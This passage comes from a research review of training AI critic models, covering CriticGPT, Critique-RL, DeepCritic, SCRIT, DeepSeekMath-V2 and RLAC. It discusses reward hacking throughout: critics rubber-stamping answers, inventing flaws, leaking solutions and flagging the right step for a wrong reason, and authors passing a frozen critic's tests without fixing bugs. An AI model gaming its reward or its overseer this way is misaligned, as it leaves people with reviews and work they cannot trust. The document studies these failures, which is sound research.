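5. A reward model learns to predict these rankings.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

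In one example, ChatGPT had correctly written a function that makes n separate empty lists. The contractor replaced the key expression with `[[]] * n`, which makes one list and refers to it n times. The result looks the same when printed, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

Inserting bugs makes the critiques easier to judge. A contractor who has just inserted a bug can tell whether each critique mentions it, while one reading critiques of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right or whether the critic has missed something important. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without the altered code performed much worse, although the grader was GPT-4. The researchers suspected that disagreement among contractors had made the reward model less reliable.

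The totals and average lengths in the paper imply that the training set had about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. That is small for language model training, but the data was expensive to collect because it took several months and contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Specialists have since used the same approach to insert errors into scientific arguments for a test set called GPQA Diamond Plus.

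CriticGPT also complicates the idea that models recognize more flaws than their critiques mention. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether a contractor had altered a piece of code, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. Critics still found the inserted bug in about 54% of those cases. A model asked to write a critique can therefore find flaws that it misses when asked only for a verdict.

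### Trading thoroughness against false alarms

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include something false or trivial. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked contractors separately whether a critique had caught the known bug, missed any serious problem, invented a problem or included a nitpick. They also told them to favor accurate and concise critiques in their overall rankings.

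Even so, reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. Without any further adjustment, CriticGPT's complaints were more precise than ChatGPT's, but on natural errors it could be less thorough. The researchers added a search procedure to make it look harder. Each of its comments begins by quoting a piece of the code, and the search makes the critic keep quoting:

1. Make the critic begin a quotation, and sample four ways for it to continue.
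2. Keep the two continuations that the reward model scores highest.
3. Make each of those begin another quotation, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four rounds of sampling.

The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28. The procedure then picks the critique with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique quotes, and λ sets how much each additional passage is worth.

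Suppose, using invented numbers, that one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the procedure picks the short critique. Raising λ to 0.3 makes the totals 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. Users can therefore change how thorough the critic is without retraining it. In most of the experiments, the search produced critiques that quoted four passages on average.

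McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models. To find out, they would have had to collect separate ratings at each setting and train a model on each set, which was too expensive. The best setting also depends on how common bugs are in the code.

### People, critics and teams

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on bugs that other contractors had inserted. Extrapolating from smaller models, McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much initial training compute to catch as many of these bugs as CriticGPT. But CriticGPT had trained on bugs of the same type.

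The more useful test used natural errors, which ChatGPT had made while answering real requests. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| Comparison on natural errors | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person using CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of two to three percentage points. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the public announcement of CriticGPT, reports only the second comparison, at 63%, so a 63% figure sometimes refers to an advantage over ChatGPT and sometimes to one over people.

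People working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. These teams wrote more thorough critiques than people alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. People alone reported the fewest invented problems and nitpicks, followed by the teams, CriticGPT and then ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues still described CriticGPT's rate as quite high. OpenAI acknowledged that contractors sometimes made rating mistakes after reading about an invented problem.

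One published example shows why people are useful for filtering critiques. A function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir_old". CriticGPT found this security hole. Its critique also listed the fact that the function opened files only for reading as a possible source of "unintended vulnerabilities". The researchers thought the critique overstated the other issues.

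The human critics in these comparisons were the contractors who normally rated ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI could have found better reviewers. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

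Contractors had already noticed all the natural errors in this test. These errors were easier for people to find than the inserted bugs and less serious on average. The 63% preference is therefore weak evidence about natural errors that people miss, where critics are most needed.

To test critiques on harder code, the researchers collected pairs of solutions to programming competition problems, where one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. They did worse on harder problems, and seeing one critique of each solution did not help them significantly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce any correct solutions to these problems, while the critic, an early version that did not use the search procedure, had only one attempt at finding each bug. More searching might have helped, but CriticGPT's success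 on ordinary code did not extend to these problems.

### Whether inserted errors teach critics to find natural ones

CriticGPT's gains carried over, at least in part, from inserted errors to natural ones. The version of ChatGPT in the main comparison had much more training than CriticGPT, so McAleese and colleagues also trained a version with a similar amount. Even without the search procedure, CriticGPT caught more natural errors than this version and raised fewer false alarms.

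But CriticGPT also picked up a bias from the inserted bugs, which testing on inserted bugs alone would not have revealed. Without search, it did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely inserted.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that inserting errors that resemble the ones models make may not be enough to remedy this. They trained small models, with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on worked solutions to multiplication problems and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, a program had inserted one to four errors, each followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

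The researchers then gave each model a partial solution that ended in an error and checked whether the model detected it. Qwen2.5 detected 94% of inserted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3's detection rate fell from 83% for inserted errors to 20% for natural ones. Qwen2.5's fell less, from 100% to 78%, but the share of errors it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. It often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

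The natural errors were similar in kind to the inserted ones. In multiplication, the program that inserted errors could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of the models' natural errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that an error's context matters. A program can put a wrong digit almost anywhere, including in steps that are easy for the model. A natural error occurs at a step where the model tends to write the wrong digit, so the model is less likely to recognize that digit as wrong.

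This experiment is weaker evidence about critics like CriticGPT. The models were tiny, learned by imitation, and were looking for the kind of errors they would make themselves. A critic reviewing another model's work might notice errors that model would miss. CriticGPT also learned from bugs that skilled people had tried to make hard to find. Still, the experiment shows that a model can train on the right errors and score well on inserted ones without learning to notice the same errors when they arise naturally.

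### The answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on a large share of the ChatGPT answers that raters had marked "flawless", to look for errors that people had missed. Most of the "flawless" answers were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing critiques and rated only 6% of them similarly poorly.

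CriticGPT's critique training used code, but it also found real problems in a mostly non-code collection, which suggests that the skill transfers across domains. Reviewers confirmed these problems far more often than would be expected from a second look alone. When the researchers started with the critiques that the critic's reward model scored highest, they found more problems and fewer invented ones.

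The two percentages are not a controlled comparison. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from re-rating "flawless" answers in general. CriticGPT may have picked out the worst answers, which a second contractor would have marked down even without a critique. Or the critiques may have helped contractors see problems they would have missed, or persuaded some of them that a minor problem was serious. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to compare contractors' ratings of the same flagged answers, with and without the critiques, against those of independent experts.

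It is also unclear how much the training on code contributed. CriticGPT started from the same model as ChatGPT, and its reward model was trained partly on ratings of ChatGPT's ordinary answers, so it might have been able to criticize non-code answers before it was trained on inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues do not report the natural baseline, which is how a prompted ChatGPT did on the same "flawless" answers. They also do not report how many of the confirmed problems were in code. If code made up a fifth of the flagged answers but most of the confirmed problems, the overall figure could still be 24% with little transfer to other subjects.

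## Critics trained by reinforcement learning, and how the choice of reward makes them fail

CriticGPT learned from human rankings of critiques, which were expensive to collect. Later projects avoid most of that cost by having a program or another model compute the reward, usually with an answer key, so nobody has to write or rank critiques during reinforcement learning. But the critic learns whatever raises its score, and it can often raise its score without finding flaws.

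In a typical setup, the critic writes several critiques of the same answer, a program scores each one, and training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like the above-average ones. A common version of this procedure is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If every critique in a group gets the same score, the critic learns nothing from that group. Researchers therefore usually first fine-tune the critic on a few thousand model-written critiques, so that it follows the format and sometimes succeeds.

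### Three rewards, and how to earn them without finding the flaw

The author is the model whose work the critic reviews. Let x be the problem, y the author's answer, c the critique, and y′ the answer the author writes after reading the critique. Let correct(y) be 1 if y's final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

| Reward | Formula | Labels needed | How a critic can earn it without explaining the flaw |
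|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 if verdict(c) = correct(y), otherwise 0 | Final answers | Guess, or solve x and compare answers |
| Location | 1 if step(c) = k, otherwise 0, where k is the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none | Every step | Name the right step for a wrong reason |
| Revision | correct(y′) | Final answers | Approve an answer that is already right, or give away the solution |

The earlier argument about 1,001, which reached a true conclusion from a false rule, shows how these rewards differ. Its conclusion matches the answer key, so the verdict reward gives nothing to a critic that points out the false rule and calls the argument flawed. The location reward gives that critic full marks, but it gives the same to one that objects to the right step for a bad reason. The revision reward gives full marks to any critique, as long as the author still concludes that 1,001 is not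 prime.

Despite its weaknesses, the verdict reward is popular because yes-or-no labels are easy to collect. For example, *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter critic that looks for answers that misread a table. The critic first learns to imitate a stronger model's critiques, then earns rewards for matching verified labels. A version that takes fewer resources trains on errors that a program inserts using four fixed rules.

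A critic can also earn the revision reward by solving the problem itself and giving the author the answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, saw this when they prompted a reasoning model to act as a critic. They told it to stop at the first wrong step, but it often went on to solve the problem and included the answer in its critique. The author's score rose, partly because the critic was good at mathematics, which wouldn't help on a problem the critic couldn't solve.

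*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains critics to advise AI agents that write software. The critics name major errors from a list of 12 categories and suggest how to recover, but their instructions forbid them from proposing specific code changes. They learn by imitating a teacher model, so this restriction comes from the examples and the prompt rather than from a reward.

### Why rewarding revisions produced poor judges

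Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that the revision reward produces poor critics when used alone, although it seems closest to what a critic is for, since a helpful critique should lead to a better answer.

Their method trains two models, an author and a critic, from the same base model. The researchers first trained the author to solve mathematics problems and to revise its answers in response to critiques. They then froze it, so any later improvement had to come from the critic. The critic started by imitating critiques from a model of similar size. The researchers had filtered these critiques by whether the revised answer was correct.

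They tried three rewards based on the author's two attempts:

- The revision reward is correct(y′).
- The change reward is correct(y′) − correct(y).
- The correction reward is 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an author answers 70 of 100 problems correctly. One critic approves every answer, and the author changes nothing. Another critic objects to every answer, and the author corrects 12 of its 30 wrong answers but changes 15 of its 70 right answers to wrong ones. The total rewards are as follows.

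| Critic | Right answers after revision | Revision reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 | 70 | 0 | 14 |
| Objects to everything | 67 | 67 | −3 | 23 |

Neither critic can tell right from wrong, and the reward determines which one scores higher. Xi and colleagues saw similar behavior when they trained critics on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. The revision and change rewards made critics too conservative, so the author model spoiled fewer right answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The correction reward made critics too aggressive, so the author model fixed more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones.

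The revision and change rewards had similar effects, which makes sense because a critic cannot change whether the original answer was right. For any given answer, the two rewards therefore differ by a constant and rank critiques in the same order.

Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind. Its comments became more helpful, but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not improve as much, and in some cases training collapsed. Xi and colleagues suggest this happened because the rewards depend on the author's response, so the critic loses no reward for a wrong verdict that the author ignores.

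Their remedy is to train in two stages. In the first, the critic earns only the verdict reward. In the second, it maximizes

correct(y′) + 0.2 × (verdict reward) − β × (drift),

where drift measures how far the critic's behavior has moved from where it was at the end of the first stage, and β sets the size of the penalty.

This made the verdicts much more accurate. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, critics trained with Critique-RL judged 82.8% of answers correctly, compared with 66.5% for critics trained only by imitation. Retroformer and CTRL, two earlier methods that reward only the author's results, reached 65.1% and 69.3%.

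When the second stage was run without the verdict reward and the drift penalty, verdict accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, fell from 68.2% after the first stage to 61.6%. With both terms, it rose to 69.9%. So training on revisions alone can damage a skill the critic already has.

Xi and colleagues report average gains for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, of 9.02 percentage points "in-domain" and 5.70 "out-of-domain". These gains compare the author's accuracy with a critic to its accuracy without one, so they include the benefit of having any critic at all.

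| Test set | No critic | Imitation only | CTRL | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 53.9% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.8% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| SVAMP (out-of-domain) | 80.3% | 83.0% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| TheoremQA (out-of-domain) | 19.4% | 20.5% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

The average gain over CTRL is about 3.9 points on the first three sets and 2.5 on the two "out-of-domain" sets. Those two sets are still mathematics, and nearly all the gain on them comes from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Xi and colleagues trained each stage for 500 steps and reported the best results, which can inflate scores if they used the test set to pick the best point in training.

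Verdict accuracy needs a baseline too. The 7B author correctly answers 75.7% of the GSM8K problems, so a critic that approved every answer would get the same score. Retroformer's critic scored 77.1%, barely better than that. Critique-RL's scored 90.4%, so it had learned to recognize many wrong answers.

The critic's comments also seem to have improved. When the researchers used an answer key to identify the wrong answers, so the critic only had to give useful feedback, Critique-RL still helped the author more than the other methods did.

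### Rewarding the critic for finding the right step

Yang and colleagues' DeepCritic uses the location reward. The critic reads a solution step by step, then gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Its reward is 1 if the number is right and 0 otherwise.

The untrained critic mostly repeated the author's reasoning and agreed with it. To teach it to look harder, the researchers had a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write the first training examples. They started with solutions from PRM800K, a data set in which people labeled every step as right or wrong:

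1. The large model critiques one step at a time.
2. It then checks the step in a different way, or looks for mistakes in its own first critique.
3. The researchers keep a solution only if the second critique agrees with the human label on every step.
4. The large model merges the two critiques of each step into one.

This produced about 4,500 critiques of whole solutions. For 14% of the wrong steps in the final set, the large model's first critique had missed the error, so the merged critiques include examples of a critic reversing its initial judgment.

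For the reinforcement learning, the researchers compared human step labels with automatic ones. They made the automatic labels by cutting a wrong solution off after each step and having a 7B model finish it many times. They called a step the first error if every completion from that step onward failed and more than half of the completions from each earlier step succeeded.

This method needs only final answers, but the labels reflect whether a particular model can reach the right answer from a step, which doesn't always match whether the step is correct. The 7B model might ignore the false rule about 1,001 and still reach the right conclusion. It would also fail on a problem too hard for it, even after a series of correct steps. The researchers discarded problems on which every sampled solution was wrong, so the automatic labels cover only problems the models could sometimes solve.

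The next table uses these test sets' version of F1, which differs from the usual one. It equals 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions whose first error the critic locates and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A critic that approves everything scores zero because it locates no errors.

| Critic | Average F1 on six test sets |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 34.1 |
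| After imitating 4,500 critiques | 54.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on 14,200 automatic labels | 63.5 |
| After reinforcement learning on 40,700 human-labeled solutions instead | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 63.4 |

Imitation produced the largest gain, bringing the small critic almost level with the large model it copied, and reinforcement learning then improved it further. The human-labeled set raised the score by 3.6 points more than the automatic one, but it was nearly three times as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that difference came from the human labels. The biggest difference, 7 points, was on MATH problems, which are also the source of PRM800K. The "automatic" critic also relied on human labels, which the researchers had used to filter the 4,500 starting critiques.

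DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model that leaked answers, did about as well without critic training as the critic trained on automatic labels. General training in reasoning may therefore teach much of the same skill, so a fair test of critic training should use a strong reasoning model as its prompted baseline.

Yang and colleagues' showcase example suggests what the location reward can miss. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. In the solution, x is the first integer and y² is the square, so 4x + 12 = y². The solution then includes the claim that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The trained critic flagged this step, which the researchers also mark as wrong. Its reason was that the claim is too strong because y only has to be even.

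But the claim is true. Since x is even, y²/4 = x + 3 is odd, so y is twice an odd number, and y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. The solution skips this reasoning, so a strict grader might object to the step. The critic's objection is still wrong, yet it would earn full marks under the location reward.

In another test, two models used critiques to revise their own solutions to 500 MATH problems. Critiques from DeepCritic, a 7B model, raised the 7B solver's accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2% and a 72B solver's from 77.0% to 82.0%. Critiques from the untrained 7B critic lowered both models' accuracy.

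### Critics that write their own training data

DeepCritic's training began by imitating a larger model, which is not possible for the most capable models. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead had a 72B model write its own training critiques. Their method, SCRIT, keeps the critiques that pass a check similar to the revision reward, then trains the model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning.

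When asked to critique a solution directly, the model often approved wrong steps, which the researchers called "rubber-stamping". They reduced this by first showing the model a correct solution to the same problem. The model then went through the solution being critiqued step by step and wrote a corrected version. If the model judged the corrected version fully right, the researchers kept the critique. They removed the reference solution during training so the critic had to learn to work without it.

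About 342,000 of 665,000 critiques passed the check, and the researchers trained the model on a balanced set of 170,000. Its F1 rose from 37.8 to 45.0 on tests that also required a valid correction, but by less than a point on PRM800K, one of the five test sets.

Tang and colleagues also compared three ways of writing critiques, using the same problems and solutions. Critiques written with a reference solution gave an F1 of 45.1 at the full data size, while direct critiques leveled off at 38.7. The third method had the model insert errors into correct solutions, and more of this data made the critic worse at correcting solutions. The inserted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables, the kind of error CriticGPT's contractors had worked hard to avoid.

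The check also filtered out a larger share of critiques on hard problems. It passed 92% of critiques on grade-school problems but only 27% on olympiad problems, so a critic trained this way gets the least practice where its help would be most useful. Even so, in smaller experiments with 10,000 critiques, choosing problems on which different models agreed more gave a higher F1 than choosing problems on which they disagreed (42.3 against 38.1). Agreement is a rough sign that a problem is easy, and the researchers suspected this was because the model wrote better critiques of easier problems.

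### Checking whether reported flaws are real

All of these methods need a final answer or a label for each step, but a mathematical proof usually has no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic for proofs trained at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

Experts scored model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for mostly sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The critic had to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Provided that it used the right format, it earned

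R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is its predicted score and s is the expert's.

This is a graded version of the verdict reward and has the same weakness. If a proof deserves 0 because of a gap in its third step, a critic can invent an error in the fifth step, predict 0 and receive the full reward.

The solution was to check the critique as well. Experts graded a sample of critiques by whether the flaws they reported were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to give these grades, and the critic's reward became

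R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 for the right format and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1.

On a validation set, the critiques' average quality grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier gave these grades, and the critic had been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from critiques that get higher grades without being better. Independent experts would have to grade a new sample to rule this out.

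The check also works in only one direction. The meta-verifier's instructions tell it to accept a critique that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. It penalizes false alarms, and only R_score penalizes missed flaws. For a proof that deserves 0.5 because of one minor gap, the rewards would be:

| What the critic does | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap and predicts 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
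| Invents a different gap and predicts 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no flaws and predicts 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the critic finds a possible gap but gives it less than a 50% chance of being real, it gets more reward on average by approving the proof. This doesn't apply to proofs with fatal errors, because approving one earns no reward. The reward therefore discourages false alarms about minor problems, but it also leads the critic to miss some real ones.

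DeepSeek also used the critic and the meta-verifier to label new proofs:

1. The critic writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a flaw several times, and the majority decides whether it is valid.
3. If enough of the critiques giving the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique reports a valid flaw, the proof gets a 1.
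5. Experts label the remaining proofs, or the researchers discard them.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling completely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figures. More critiques make it less likely a flaw escapes, but they don't help with a type of flaw the critic never recognizes. Proofs with that type of flaw get a 1, and the next round trains the critic to approve them.

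The author model also learned to assess its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws in them. Its reward is now 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for how accurately it assesses the proof. An author that writes a proof that scores 0 and describes its flaws accurately receives 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is correct receives nothing.

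The finished system fully solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, according to expert graders. It kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 checks by the critic or it ran out of attempts. This is good evidence that the critic was useful on hard problems, because a critic that passed bad proofs would have led to wrong submissions. These scores don't measure how often the critic is wrong about proofs by other authors.

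### When the author learns to avoid the critic

*RLAC* (2025) trains the author and the critic together so that the critic can keep up as the author changes. The critic names one specific failure it expects, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that will break a program, and an outside checker tests for it. If the checker confirms the failure, the critic earns 1 and the author 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

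The programming experiment compared this critic with a frozen one. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The frozen critic had started to repeat small variations of earlier tests, which the author learned to pass without fixing its bugs. Theory predicts this decline in a critic's measured accuracy, although part of any decline could also come from the author making fewer errors.

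The frozen critic did more harm in the biography experiment. With a 4B author, it looked slightly better than the trained critic on factual precision alone, 0.825 against 0.817. But the author facing the frozen critic reached that precision by making fewer claims. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, while those by the author facing the trained critic contained 21.6.

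Even the trained critic raised many false alarms. By the sixteenth round, about 60% of the facts it challenged were correct, compared with 81% for the frozen critic. A reliable checker prevents these false alarms from doing much damage. With random labels in place of the checker's results, the author ended up less accurate than before training.

This reward guards against invented flaws better than the others, because the critic earns it only when the checker confirms a specific failure. But it gives no extra credit for finding more flaws or more serious ones, so a critic can earn the full reward by naming one wrong date in a biography full of errors. It also works only for flaws that a checker can confirm. Wikipedia can confirm a birth date, and running a program can show that it fails, but neither can show that an experiment in a research plan measures the wrong thing.

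### Critics weaker than the author, and problems that are too hard

A critic may not need to be as capable as the author. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether a small model's comments could help a larger one. A weak critic can point out a forgotten condition or suggest checking a special case, even if it can't find the answer itself.

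With a 3.8B critic and a 14B author, revision raised accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following detailed instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. These comparisons don't include an author that revises without a critique, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

Jin and colleagues then trained the author to answer as it would after reading a critique, but without needing one. They kept a critique for training only if

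h = (revised answer is correct) × (critique is relevant and useful)

equaled 1, where each term is 0 or 1. This product guards against a critique that gets credit for an improvement it didn't cause. But the correctness check needs an answer key, which would not exist in the situation that motivates the method, where the supervisor can't judge the final answer.

The method trains the author but not the critic. On 121 held-out science questions, the author's average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. This is weak evidence of a lasting gain, because the test set is small and the peak is the best of ten rounds.

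Answer keys are also less useful when a problem is too hard for the author. If all of its attempts are wrong, they all get a reward of 0 and GRPO has nothing to learn from. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that all eight attempts were wrong on 823 of 5,584 MATH training problems. A critic could help by giving a nearly right attempt more reward than a hopeless one.

In that study, the critic's scores did vary among failed attempts, and on hard problems it could separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. Across the full set of problems, training the author on the critic's reward worked as well as training it on the answer key. It worked less well on the hard problems alone, where a substitute for the answer key would be most valuable.

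### The studies compared

The gains in the table below are not comparable. DeepCritic and SCRIT measure how well the critic locates errors, while Critique-RL, RLAC and the weak-critic study measure how well the author does. DeepCritic and SCRIT also score error location by different rules. Yang and colleagues measured an average F1 of 54.6 for the prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Tang and colleagues measured 37.8 for the same model, but they also required a valid correction and used one fewer test set.

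| Study | Training data | Source of labels | Reward or filter | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 7B | 6,000 critiques, then problems from three training sets | Answer key | Verdict, then revision plus verdict | Author's accuracy on MATH, GSM8K and AQuA | 61.6% to 70.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, automatic labels | 4,500 critiques, then 14,200 solutions | Human step labels for the critiques, then repeated completions | Location | Critic's F1 on six test sets | 34.1 to 63.5 |
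| Yang and colleagues, human labels | 4,500 critiques, then 40,700 solutions | Human step labels | Location | Critic's F1 on the same six sets | 34.1 to 67.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | 170,000 critiques by the model itself | Answer key, reference solutions and the model's own check | Filter: valid correction | Critic's F1 on five test sets, with correction | 37.8 to 45.0 |
| Shao and colleagues | Scored proofs of problems from a pool of 17,503 | Experts, later the models themselves | Score × check on reported flaws | Critique quality, graded by the meta-verifier | 0.85 to 0.96 |
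| *RLAC*, 8B | Biographies of 120 people | Wikipedia | Confirmed error | Author's factual precision on 50 other people | 0.653 to 0.889 |
| Jin and colleagues, 4B author | 129 science questions | Answer key and a usefulness check | Filter: correct revision and useful critique | Author's accuracy on 121 questions, best round | 38.2% to 42.7% |

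## Expert-annotated flawed arguments: what labels cost and what models miss

Most of the critics trained by reinforcement learning worked on mathematics, where an answer key can supply the labels. In medicine or law, an expert has to read the argument and say what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,432 usable solutions and arguments that experts annotated in this way. The collection is meant for testing critics rather than training them. It is small, and Recchia and colleagues say on the project's website that only some parts may suit research on training models step by step.

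### Where the flaws came from

The collection has five datasets. One of them, CELS, covers three subjects, including Lojban, an invented language with a grammar modeled on formal logic.

| Dataset | What the critic reads | Usable / total | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to medical exam questions | 222 / 319 | Natural errors on questions selected to be hard for models |
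| Modified TheoremQA | Step-by-step solutions to problems that apply a theorem | 190 / 190 | A model inserted errors, and people corrected the results by hand |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Step-by-step solutions to graduate-level science questions | 382 / 396 | Specialists sharpened wrong solutions to make them deceptive |
| Python650 | Programs, and arguments about whether they work | 1,266 / 1,296 | Bugs that GPT-4 had missed, and bad arguments by models |
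| CELS | Answers about law, surgery and Lojban | 372 / 452 | Model-written answers that specialists reviewed sentence by sentence |

Python650 also includes two model-written arguments for each of 648 programs, one claiming that the program works and the other that it doesn't. Programmers reviewed these arguments, so researchers can ask a critic about either the program or an argument about it.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A function is supposed to return the largest number in a list. It starts with a best value of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds something larger, so it wrongly returns 0 if every number is negative. Suppose an argument says the function is wrong because it crashes on an empty list. The verdict is right, but the reason is false, because the function returns 0 for an empty list. A critic that checks only whether the function works will approve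 the argument.

### The price of a reliable label

Annotators took a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and flagged 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable, according to the preprint *FindTheFlaws* (2025). If the mean time was close to the median, one pass through the set took about 154 hours, or 42 minutes for each usable question. The total time was higher because several clinicians contributed to the reference labels.

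An even larger share of the Lojban solutions, 72 of 192, was unusable. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond Plus, which contain deliberate errors, together had only 14 unusable solutions out of 586.

For building training data, the preprint's most useful figure is that 323 of the 648 Python650 arguments for the right verdict had problems. A researcher who labeled these arguments by their verdicts alone would have marked all 648 as sound and mislabeled about half.

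Specialists also disagree about where an argument goes wrong, even in physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) collects 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions chosen to be very hard for models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, and nobody inserted errors. In a pilot, six annotators independently reviewed the same 18 solutions to other questions from the exam.

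| What the annotators had to decide | How often pairs agreed |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93.0% |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first wrong one? | 43.4% |
| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 64.3% |

Much of the disagreement was about exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and then abandons it. The researchers decided that a false claim counts as an error even in an abandoned attempt, but that trying an approach that doesn't work does not. They also dropped a question about the type of error because annotators put about three-quarters of the errors into two categories.

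For the main set, physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two models separately debated the labels for all of them. When the physicists and the models both named a wrong step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The team also checked the exam's answers and found that 16 of 99 were wrong or physically impossible.

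This limits what a location score can mean. If two physicists would often name different steps, a critic that names a step other than the reference one may still have found a real error, and a reward for naming exactly the reference step would penalize it. Yes-or-no labels are more consistent but less informative.

### What the models caught

Recchia and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on both tasks, using prompting without fine-tuning. The table gives the best model's result on each dataset. Verdict scores are F1 with "sound" as the positive class. The second column shows the score a critic would get by approving everything, calculated from the numbers of sound and flawed items.

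| Dataset | Verdict: approve everything | Verdict: best model | Verdict: expert | Error identified: best model | Error identified: expert or substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.67 | 0.80 | – | 69.1% | 78.5% (substitute) |
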